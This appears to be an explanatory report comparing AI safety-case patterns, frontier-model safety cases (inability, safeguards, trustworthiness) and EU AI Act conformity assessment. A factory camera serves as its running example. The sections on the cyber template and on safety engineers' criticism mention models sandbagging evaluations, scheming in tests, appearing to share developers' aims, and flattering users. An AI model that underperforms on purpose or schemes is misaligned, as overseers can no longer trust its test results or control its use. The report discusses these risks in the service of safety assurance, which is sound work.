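- engineers have found and removed the cause of a failure
- the system lacks the means or ability to do harm
- the system follows a recognised standard.

The evidence falls into seven families: tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proof, records from real use, and studies of how a model works inside. The types overlap, and Lee and colleagues intend them as aids to writing an argument, not as categories that each argument must fit.

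Lee and colleagues' rules for reasoning are looser than those of Assurance 2.0. In one example, they conclude that a new language model is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as widely used models. Bloomfield and Rushby would want side-claims that the benchmarks cover the important dangers and that the widely used models are safe enough. Lee and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can't guarantee future behaviour.

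They then combine the types into four patterns.

| Pattern | Problem | Top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Tests keep revealing new hazards | The system is safe for these tasks under these controls |
| Marginal risk without ground truth | Nobody has the right answers | The system is at least as safe as a named alternative |
| Continuous evolution | The system keeps changing | The system is still acceptably safe after this update |
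| Threshold comparator | Several limits apply and may conflict | The system meets the stated limits in this setting |

These patterns depend very little on how a system is implemented. The marginal-risk pattern uses only the results of two systems, so it could compare a language model with a set of fixed rules or with a person. But it can show that one system does as well as another without anyone knowing why, which makes it hard to predict what will happen when conditions change.

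### Testing the framework on government tenders

Lee and colleagues tried the marginal-risk pattern on a pilot system for evaluating bids for government contracts. Normally, two people score each bid independently and then settle their differences. In the pilot, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, replaced one of them. The developers gave it the scoring rules but didn't train it on past decisions, because its scores might then have matched the human reviewer's simply because it imitated earlier reviewers. Since bids have no correct scores, the top claim was that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

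Human pairs and human-AI pairs both scored 200 synthetic tenders. The average rate of inconsistency was 3.0% for the human pairs and 2.8% for the human-AI pairs, both below the 5% limit. Lee and colleagues concluded that the government could safely adopt the AI reviewer.

The numbers only weakly support that conclusion. Two reviewers who both favour large companies will agree more often, so consistency doesn't establish fairness. Synthetic tenders may also lack the oddities that make real ones hard to score. The limit is ambiguous because Lee and colleagues use Δ both for the difference between the rates, −0.2 percentage points, and for the 2.8% rate. If the limit applies to the difference, inconsistency could have risen from 3% to 8% and the AI would still have passed.

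If an inconsistency means a tender on which the reviewers disagreed, the sample is also too small. 2.8% of 200 tenders is between five and six, and the two processes differ by less than half a tender. Even with only five disagreements, a true rate of about 5.2%, slightly above the limit, would be compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

### Three arguments for frontier models

Proposals for frontier models mostly concern catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone attack a power grid. Buhl and colleagues described three ways to argue in 2024 that a model won't cause one. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, give similar definitions, drawing on a scheme that Clymer and colleagues had published earlier that year:

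- Inability: the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards.
- Safeguards: the model might be able to cause the harm, but the measures around it prevent this. Control arguments belong here.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm, but it consistently behaves well.

An inability argument says that an AI system is safe because it can't cause the harm, just as a machine with a foam blade can't cut anyone. A control argument relies on safeguards around the system, like a camera that stops the blade of a factory's cutting machine before it injures someone. Trustworthiness arguments have no counterpart in such machines. They are closer to the reason people let a good driver use a car that could kill someone.

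Inability arguments depend least on the implementation, because the developer doesn't have to explain why the model fails or show that a particular filter works. An argument from safeguards has to cover the actual filters, access rules and monitoring. To argue that a model is trustworthy, a developer needs to know how training shaped its behaviour and why it would behave the same way outside the tests. Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument for their template because it was the simplest and best understood type. Developers in 2024 mostly relied on inability arguments, often without stating them explicitly.

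### The cyber inability template, from top claim to evidence

The template's main claim is that releasing the model would pose no unacceptable cyber risk. A complete safety case would also include claims about other dangers and a claim that the separate risks don't add up to an unacceptable total. "Unacceptable" remains a matter of judgement. Buhl and colleagues used a number in their sketch, a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Goemans and colleagues avoid such numbers because they think nobody can yet evaluate them reliably for frontier AI.

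Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble known attacks, and novel ones. Testers can prepare for conventional attacks, but they can't write tests for attacks nobody has imagined, so the developer has to watch for novel attacks after release. Goemans and colleagues treat it as logically true that the two categories cover all attacks, but this holds only if everyone uses the same definition of "conventional". Otherwise the argument could miss an attack that mixes old and new methods, like the hazard that fell between the two classes of risk in the ALARP pattern.

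For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technically skilled person without security expertise who uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer must test at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities. If the AI model doesn't help with those, it is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

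Testers can't let volunteers attack a real power station, so the template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver looks for a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The claim that the model doesn't give dangerous help holds if non-experts using it perform worse than the next level of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Suppose that, with only a search engine, non-experts solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 40%. The claim holds if non-experts solve 25% with the model's help, but not if they solve 45%.

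This step requires side-claims that the exercises predict success in real attacks and that the thresholds are set correctly. Experiments with people of different skill levels would give the best support, although volunteers may be less determined than criminals. One of the template's defeaters is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose exercises that the model does badly on.

The lowest claims concern the test results and the effort behind them, since a low score could mean the testers didn't try hard enough. Testers should try different prompts, give the model tools and train it further on relevant examples until more work brings little improvement. An independent reviewer then checks their report and the records of each run. The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training can help reveal a hidden ability, but Goemans and colleagues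 acknowledge that it may fail. A state with its own private collection of software weaknesses might also achieve more with the model than the testers could.

The upper part of the template could apply to almost any tool that might help an attacker, including a conventional program that scans software for weaknesses. The lower part, which covers prompts and further training, was clearly written for language models.

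### What remains when a model passes the test

By 2026, the strongest models no longer fitted the template's main premise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the institute's simulated network attack. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level of its scale for cyber capability. A model that completes the simulation might still fail against a real, defended target such as a power station, but a developer can't base an inability argument on a test that the model passes.

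The template remains usable for weaker models, and much of it still applies when the argument relies on safeguards instead. The attackers, methods and targets stay the same, but the claim about each risk model changes from "the model can't give this help" to "this attacker can't get this help past the safeguards". Testers have to show that they tried hard enough to defeat the safeguards, rather than that they tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

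Developers who switch from an inability argument to a safeguards argument also need to choose their tests differently. Under an inability argument, they can start with the easiest attack, because a model that fails there will probably fail at harder ones. A filter that stops a novice may not stop an expert, so a safeguards argument has to cover the most capable and persistent attackers. Switching doesn't help a developer that lets people download the model, because users can then run it without the filters on the developer's computers.

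### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues object that the template's branch on novel attacks includes no argument for why its evidence is enough to support its claim. The claim is that the model poses no risk of such attacks, and the evidence consists of monitoring arrangements, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

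The missing argument might be that the developer will detect any new kind of attack and switch off the model within seven days, and that no such attack can do unacceptable damage in that time. The procedures give some support to the seven-day claim, which Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify, but none to the claim about damage. Goemans and colleagues list two of the problems as defeaters: harm may occur too fast for monitoring to catch, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. Even if every step held, the argument would show only that the damage would be limited, not that there was no risk.

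More broadly, Feakins and colleagues criticize frontier safety cases for concentrating on deployment, and they use aircraft to explain why. Manufacturers test engines against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash during tests. A safety case that begins with a finished AI model leaves out similar decisions, such as what to remove from the training data or whether to build a model whose reasoning is harder for people to read.

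Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards not detailed enough. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage could reach that scale. In older industries, engineers would first record the badly specified goal as a hazard and then assess how likely and how serious the harm might be.

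An alternative pattern, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), starts from the goal that the system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact and has a branch for each hazardous event. Two branches are developed in detail: one for a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and one for a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Each branch is divided into development, deployment and the period after deployment, with evidence for each phase.

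A risk assessment supports these branches. Developers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce its risk, and finally ask a named risk owner to accept what remains. For weapons, they can't remove every relevant text from the training data, so they train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add safeguards for those that still get through. Training on people's ratings may also make the model more likely to flatter users, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that risk.

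Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that reduced the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often people use the model and what harm a failure could cause. If the rate in use were 1%, a million tasks would produce 10,000 instances of scheming.

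This structure makes it harder to overlook a phase of development, but it doesn't guarantee better arguments. The lowest goals in the diagram rest directly on evidence, as GSN allows. That evidence comes from published research on various models, so the diagram shows what such a case could look like, but not that any one model is safe.

Goemans and colleagues had anticipated some of this criticism. They limited their template to release decisions, called it a proof of concept and expected later safety cases to inform decisions about training. They also suggested using established hazard analysis methods to check that a full safety case covers all the major risks. Buhl and colleagues had also mentioned safety cases that cover a system's whole life.

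A stronger reply is that developers often can't predict a model's abilities from its design, so safety cases for AI have to rely more on tests of the finished model. But developers choose the training data and decide whether to start training, and a safety case written after those decisions can't improve them. The reply also doesn't fill the gap in the branch on novel attacks.

### Which change triggers which check

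In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed a way to keep a safety case's argument up to date. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the developer links claims to measurements from the running system, called safety performance indicators. When a measurement leaves its permitted range, software can identify the claims that depend on it, and people revise the safety case with some automated help. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a cyber safety case.

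The continuous-evolution pattern that Lee and colleagues published in 2026 adds rules for updates. The developer needs a procedure for approving each update and reversing it if necessary, a comparison with the previous version, indicators that stay within preset limits, and a dated record of who approved the revised safety case.

The triggers in the following table come mainly from Buhl, Goemans, Lee and their colleagues. Each check follows from the claim that the change puts in doubt.

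| Change | Claim in doubt | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | The test results apply to the current version | Repeat the tests and compare the results with a fixed baseline |
| The developer adds a tool, database or new prompt | The system's abilities and limits are unchanged | Test the whole system, even if the model is the same |
| Somebody finds a better way to get results from the model | The testers found its full abilities | Repeat the ability tests with the new method |
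| Improvements use up the safety margin | The model is still below the threshold | Write a new safety case |
| A new kind of attack appears | The list of risk models is complete | Add the attack, test for it and consider taking the model offline |
| An indicator leaves its permitted range | The claim linked to that indicator | Investigate, and reverse the update if necessary |
| Different people start using the system | The operating context is unchanged | Review the hazards and the evidence for the new users |

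Lee and colleagues ask for "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version, but a small test can fail to detect a serious decline. Suppose the old camera network misses 1 person in 2,000 and an update doubles the rate to 1 in 1,000. In 1,000 trials of each, the team would expect an average of 0.5 misses from the old network and 1 from the new, and no statistical test could detect that difference. The developer should instead have to show that the new version is worse by no more than a stated margin, as in the marginal-risk pattern.

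Small declines can also accumulate. If each of ten updates raises the miss rate by 10%, the final rate is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original. A network that at first missed 1 person in 2,000 would then miss about 1.3 in 1,000, which is over the factory's limit. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the decline.

When an outside supplier changes a model without notice, the factory has to detect the change on its own. It could ask the assistant the same 300 questions every night, with settings that normally produce the same answers. If an update changed 1% of the answers workers might receive, and the 300 questions were a random sample, the chance of seeing at least one change would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Someone would still have to judge whether any changed answer was dangerous.

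Lee and colleagues expect large systems to produce more monitoring data than people can review, and note that developers still lack common standards and reliable software for updating arguments automatically. Indicators also cover only what someone chose to measure. If the assistant starts explaining how to bypass the lock, the count of wrong part numbers will stay within its range. The factory needs a way for workers to report such an answer, and a person with the authority to switch off the assistant while the team investigates.

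## How conformity assessment works

The factory's manager may not have time to read a safety case for the camera, and may ask the supplier for a certificate instead. A certificate is one possible result of a conformity assessment. ISO/IEC 17000, the standard for the field's vocabulary, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled (ISO/IEC, 2020). The requirements may come from a law, a technical standard or a contract. An assessment can cover a product, a service, a company's management or a person's skill at welding.

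EU law defines conformity assessment slightly differently, as demonstrating "whether" the requirements have been fulfilled (cited in Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). This wording makes it clearer that an assessment can find the requirements unmet.

### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a standard requires the camera to send its stop signal within 0.15 seconds and to stop the blade if its cable breaks. In the first step, selection, the assessor decides which requirements apply, which test methods to use and which cameras to examine. Determination then produces the facts. For example, a laboratory times the signal and pulls out the cable. In the review, somebody checks whether the results are enough. If the laboratory tested only at 20 degrees but the standard covers 5 to 35, the reviewer might ask for more tests. The next step is to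 decide whether the camera meets the requirements. If it does, the last step is attestation, which means issuing a statement that the camera meets them.

The statement is based on the cameras the assessor examined at the time. To keep it valid, some schemes add surveillance, which means repeating part of the assessment, perhaps once a year, on cameras from the production line.

If the supplier does all this itself, the assessment is first-party. If the factory tests the camera before paying for it, the assessment is second-party, because the factory has a user's interest in the product. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no such interest, but it may want to keep the supplier as a customer, since the supplier usually chooses and pays it. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, report that scholars have criticised the EU for entrusting AI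 assessments to private bodies that have such contracts with suppliers.

A declaration is a first-party attestation, in which the supplier states that its own product meets the requirements. Certification is a third-party attestation. Inspection and audit are ways of collecting facts before attestation. An inspector examines the product or its installation, and may need to use professional judgement if the requirements are general. An auditor reads records and interviews staff, for example to check whether the supplier follows its own procedure for testing new versions of the network.

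An accreditation body attests that an assessor, such as a laboratory or certifier, is competent and impartial in a particular kind of work. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which acts as a public authority. Jacobs and colleagues list separate standards for testing laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025), inspection bodies (17020), certifiers of products (17065) and certifiers of management systems (17021-1). The scope of an assessor's accreditation matters because a laboratory accredited to measure stopping times may know nothing about neural networks.

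### From essential requirements to the CE mark

EU product laws mostly state the results products must achieve, known as essential requirements, and leave the technical detail to standards. According to the European Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard, reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text then becomes a harmonised standard, and a manufacturer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

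Manufacturers don't have to use harmonised standards, but without them they must show in another way that they meet the law. The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. If a standard for cameras covered cable faults and response times but not the recognition of crouching people, the manufacturer would need other evidence that the camera recognises them.

Each law also specifies who must check the product. Most laws draw on a common set of procedures called modules, lettered A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment itself. Several of the others involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out assessments under a given law. Accreditation is the preferred way for such a body to demonstrate its competence, but the state decides separately whether to designate it.

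At the end of the assessment, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Both are the manufacturer's own statements, even if a notified body has issued a certificate. Under module A, a product can carry the mark without anyone outside the company having examined it.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies this approach to AI, but requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law governing that product requires a third-party assessment. Annex III of the act lists other high-risk uses, including biometric identification, education, employment and law enforcement. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for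 instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

The requirements for the system are in Articles 9 to 15.

| Article | Subject | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10 | Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Write a file from which an authority can judge compliance |
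| 12 | Record-keeping | Build in automatic logs |
| 13 | Information for users | Explain what the system can do, how accurate it is and where it may fail |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each |

The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, with written procedures for designing and testing the system, managing data, monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents.

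None of these articles sets a numerical limit like the one in the camera's safety case, which is 1 missed person in 1,000. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to achieve "appropriate" accuracy and state the accuracy achieved, but the act doesn't specify how many good applicants the software may reject. Harmonised standards can make such requirements more precise. Until they do, the provider has to propose a level, and whoever assesses the system has to judge whether it is high enough.

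### Who assesses an AI system

Under Article 43, the procedure depends on why the system is high-risk. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment and education, the provider assesses its own system through "internal control", and no outsider has to review the system before it goes on sale. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), a copy of the relevant annex, lists three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, and checks that the design process and the monitoring after sale match that documentation.

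Biometric systems have a stricter rule. If the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications the Commission has adopted in their place, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it must use a notified body, which follows Annex VII. The notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, and has access to the data used for training and testing. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it runs its own. It can examine the trained model only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

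The Commission can extend Annex VII to the other uses on the list. It must first consider how effective internal control has been, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page.

For products such as medical devices and lifts, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the assessment also covers the AI requirements. This avoids two parallel assessments, but the older procedures were not designed for AI. Jacobs and colleagues compared the procedures in all these laws and found that several, including modules B, C, F and G, do not require an audit of the manufacturer's quality management system. Under the AI Act's own procedures, that system is a central part of the assessment.

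The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, addressed this gap when it came into force on 27 July 2026, ten days after Jacobs and colleagues published their article. Its revised Article 43 requires an assessment of the quality management system for these products too, and applies Annex VII's rules on later surveillance. It also confirms that a manufacturer need not use a notified body merely because a product contains high-risk AI. The manufacturer can choose a route without one if the product's law offers it and the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

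Jacobs and colleagues also criticise the first test for high risk because it depends on the product's own law, and this criticism still stands. A product that needed no third-party assessment before it contained AI generally isn't high-risk afterwards, even if the AI makes it more dangerous. Their example is custom-made diagnostic software, which needs no third-party assessment even if a wrong result could kill the patient, because among custom-made devices the medical device rules require one only for certain implants.

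### How long an assessment lasts

Under Article 44 of the AI Act, a notified body's certificate is valid for at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for uses in Annex III. The provider can have it extended after a reassessment, subject to the same limits. A provider that uses internal control receives no certificate but must keep its declaration of conformity up to date.

An AI system needs a new assessment whenever it is substantially modified. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. For example, if a system was sold to check employees' faces at an office door, using it to search for suspects in a railway station would change its purpose and require a new assessment.

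If every change required reassessment, systems that continue to learn after sale would need it constantly. The act therefore exempts changes that the provider has determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The provider of the face-recognition system could plan to retrain it every month and release each new version only if it makes no more than 1 error in 1,000 on a fixed set of pictures. The protection this gives depends on the pictures. If none of them shows a person in a headscarf, a new version could become much worse at recognising such people and still pass.

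### The camera under the Machinery Regulation

The camera that guards the cutting machine comes under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Most machines can go through module A, but Annex I lists products with stricter rules. A notified body must always assess the products in Part A, which include safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Part B includes other devices that detect people. Their manufacturers can do the assessment themselves if harmonised standards for that kind of device cover all the relevant requirements.

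The laser scanner with a fixed rule belongs in Part B. The camera is harder to place because its network is trained on pictures before delivery and then stays the same until the supplier updates it. "Self-evolving" could describe any behaviour that comes from training, or only behaviour that changes during use. On the second reading, the camera would also belong in Part B. The supplier should settle which reading applies before choosing a procedure, since the answer may also determine whether the camera counts as high-risk AI.

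If the camera is in Part A, the supplier has three routes.

| Route | What the notified body examines | What happens with later cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Type examination (module B), followed by production control (module C) | The technical documentation and a specimen | The manufacturer ensures that they match the approved type |
| Full quality assurance (module H) | The manufacturer's quality system for design, production and testing | The manufacturer checks them, and the notified body audits the quality system periodically |
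| Unit verification (module G) | The documentation and the individual camera | Each one needs its own examination |

Type examination would suit a supplier that makes many identical cameras. Examining one specimen reveals a lot about the network, because every camera runs the same copy, but less about production faults. If 2 in 100 cameras leave the factory with a loose lens, a single specimen has a 98% chance of not having the fault, so the supplier's own production checks have to find the faulty ones. An update to the network changes every camera at once, so the supplier must tell the notified body about any modification that may affect the camera's compliance or the conditions of its certificate.

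Full quality assurance (module H) would suit a supplier that often releases new models, since the notified body approves the supplier's way of working instead of certifying each design. The notified body then relies heavily on the supplier's engineers. According to Jacobs and colleagues, European accreditation bodies generally prefer the management-system standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, for assessors who use module H, but also require the auditors to know the product. An auditor who knows only how to check procedures might confirm that the supplier ran its 2,995 trials but miss that none of them included a crouching person.

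Unit verification suits a camera built for one unusual machine. It is the most direct check of the hardware, but examining one camera doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to establish how often its network fails to detect people.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed for machinery

The Omnibus changed how the AI Act applies to the camera by moving machinery from Section A of the act's Annex I to Section B. Under Section A, Articles 9 to 15 would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machines. Only a few provisions apply under Section B, including the classification rule and the rules on testing in real conditions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an article from a French organisation for occupational risk prevention, concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

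The Commission has to reintroduce the AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation by adding health and safety requirements for high-risk AI. These must reflect Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity with the new requirements.

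From January 2027 until then, a supplier has to meet the Machinery Regulation as it stands. The regulation already contains some rules for self-evolving systems. For example, the machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.

The move also affects quality management, because the Omnibus's fix for the gap that Jacobs and colleagues identified covers only products in Section A. For machinery, the Commission's new power lets it add requirements but not rewrite the assessment procedures. A camera might then have to meet a quality management requirement while going through a type examination, which includes no regular audits of the manufacturer's quality system. How well that works will depend on the Commission's wording.

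### Dates, standards and notified bodies

The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

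A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without an assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published documents and 35 in development, but many of these are reports or general standards that don't directly support the act's requirements. The first standard that does is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14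 October 2026 as the date it starts to apply as a harmonised standard. A provider that follows EN 18286 still has to show separately that its system meets Articles 9 to 15.

Standards for those articles are less advanced. The following dates come from the drafts and catalogue entries for CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. An enquiry is the stage at which national standards bodies comment on a draft.

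| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent for enquiry in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent for enquiry in May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |

After publication, the Commission must review each standard before citing it. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to its date of application. If the logging standard appears at the end of May 2027 and takes as long, it will be ready about three months before the December deadline. A longer delay would matter most to providers of biometric systems, who can't choose internal control unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

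To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft if the enquiry has a positive result. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they then leave comments made during the enquiry for the next version. The first edition of a standard could therefore give a presumption of conformity despite containing a fault that someone pointed out during the enquiry, although the Commission might still catch it in its review.

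Notified bodies also need time to prepare, because each must apply for designation under the AI Act and specify which kinds of system it can assess. The Omnibus introduced codes for these kinds, including separate codes for image processing, text processing and generative AI. A body competent to assess a system that reads X-rays might not be competent to assess a chatbot. The list has no code for machinery, so the body that assesses the camera needs a designation under the Machinery Regulation instead.

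To prevent a shortage of assessment bodies, the Omnibus lets those that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, if the authorities have checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. The bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The preamble describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months from July 2026. On that reading, it would end about six months before the duties for those products begin in August 2028, so it would mainly help manufacturers that want an early assessment. The bodies would need full designation by the time the duties begin.

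### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

AI companies can also obtain voluntary certificates. A common one is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires an organisation to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, run internal audits and correct the problems it finds. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can apply it.

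The certificate covers this management system, not the safety of a model. An auditor visiting the camera's supplier would look for a procedure for testing new versions of the network and for records showing that staff follow it. If the procedure allows the camera to miss 10 people in 1,000 but the cutting machine's safety case allows only 1, the supplier can follow the procedure perfectly and still sell a camera that misses too many people. The auditor also checks only a sample of the records. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year, but a new version of the network doesn't need the certifier's approval.

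A buyer should also check the scope of the certificate. The supplier decides which parts of its business to include, so the certificate may cover the team that runs its customer chatbot and leave out the team that trains the camera's network. The standard also lists controls, and the supplier can leave some out if it justifies each omission in a document called a statement of applicability.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The EU had a separate standard written for Article 17 because the act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives. Some of the work, such as records of tests and incidents, can be used for both.

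The certificate is still useful to a buyer who wants to know whether the supplier will record and investigate complaints. For evidence about the camera, the buyer has to ask for the test results or for a certificate from a body that examined the product. Under the rules for certifiers of management systems, the supplier may not put the certification mark on the camera or its packaging, because people could think the camera itself had been certified.

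## How a pattern, a safety case and a conformity assessment differ

The camera's supplier could send the factory a filled-in pattern, a safety case or a certificate. All three concern safety, but each is used to answer a different question, and answering one does not answer the others.

| | Safety-case pattern | Safety case | Conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What would somebody have to show to argue that a system of this kind is safe? | Is this system safe enough for this use in this place? | Does this product, process or organisation meet the specified requirements? |
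| Object examined | None, until an author fills in the pattern | One version of a system in its operating context | Whatever the requirements cover, such as a specimen, a design file or a management system |
| Who sets the criterion | The pattern's author chooses the kind of criterion and usually leaves the value open | The developer proposes and justifies it, unless a law or regulator has fixed it | A legislator, standards body or customer, before the assessment starts |
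| Who must show what | Whoever uses the pattern must supply the facts and the evidence | The developer must show that the risk is acceptable | The supplier must show that it meets each requirement |
| Result | An argument with open places | A conclusion about safety, with its limits and remaining doubts | A declaration or certificate that the requirements are met |
| Legal effect | None, unless a regulator requires the pattern | None by itself, but a licence may depend on a regulator accepting it | Under EU product law, the supplier may sell the product |
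| When the system changes | The pattern stays the same, and the author fills it in again | The developer rechecks every claim the change could affect | The supplier needs a new assessment if the rules count the change as substantial |

### Rows that are easy to misread

When developers propose their own criteria, the limits can differ greatly. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 0.1% limit on the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe while it is deployed. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a limit of 1 in 10 million per year. For a system deployed for one year, the first limit is 10,000 times as high as the second, although both concern events that could kill a thousand people or more. A reader therefore learns very little from the claim that the risk is below the limit unless the limit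 is also stated.

The row on who must show what does not show that the starting assumption can also differ. Buhl and colleagues say that a reviewer should assume a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. A harmonised standard can reverse this. Suppose one requires a camera to detect crouching people and tests this with ten staged entries. A camera that detects all ten is presumed to conform, and an authority that disputes this must produce its own evidence. But ten successes are compatible with a camera that misses 26% of crouching people, at 95% confidence. The reviewer of a safety case could reject the claim for that reason alone.

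"When the system changes" means different things in the last two columns. If the factory replaces the lamps in its hall, the camera is unchanged and its certificate remains valid, but the safety case may no longer hold because it depends on the lighting staying within the tested range. ISO (2022) lists changes in a system's design, environment and use as reasons to update an assurance case. Conversely, if the provider of software that reads X-rays removes the automatic logs, the software's diagnoses are as accurate as before, but it no longer complies with the AI Act.

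Some proposals combine safety cases with conformity assessment. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds and to revoke the system's certification if new evidence invalidates it. The certificate would then depend on the safety case's argument, so a change where the system is used could invalidate both.

### Four cases that separate them

Suppose the winter sun shines through a window for 20 minutes each afternoon and blinds the camera. The standard for cameras includes no test for glare, so the camera passes every test the laboratory runs and the supplier gets its certificate. The certificate is correct, even though the machine is dangerous. The people who write a safety case could also overlook the sun, but their case would then contain a false claim, that the list of hazards is complete. The certificate contains no such claim, so the fault lies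 in the standard.

Under Article 82 of the EU's AI Act, an authority may find that a high-risk system complies with the act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to RGPD's *Article 82* page, the authority must then require the company responsible to remove the risk without undue delay. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 82* page adds that the provider must do this for all affected systems on the market, and that the Commission decides whether the authority's measures were justified. The article doesn't apply directly to the camera, because most of the act no longer covers machinery, but it would apply to X-ray software that passed its assessment and then missed fractures in small children.

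A system can also be safe and fail its assessment. Suppose the standard requires a stop signal within 0.15 seconds and a slower camera takes 0.2. The signal then takes 0.05 seconds to reach the brake and the blade takes 0.3 to stop, for a total of 0.55 seconds, in which a person moving at 2 metres per second covers 1.1 metres. The factory moves the edge of the zone from 1 metre to 1.5 metres beyond arm's reach of the blade, so the blade still stops in time. The safety argument is sound, but the system fails the assessment because the camera exceeds the 0.15-second limit.

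The supplier's options depend on where the requirement comes from. If it comes from a harmonised standard, the supplier loses the presumption of conformity but can use its safety case as evidence that the camera meets the law. It may also lose the right to carry out its own conformity assessment of the camera. If the requirement is in the law, as automatic logging is for high-risk AI, a safety argument cannot replace it.

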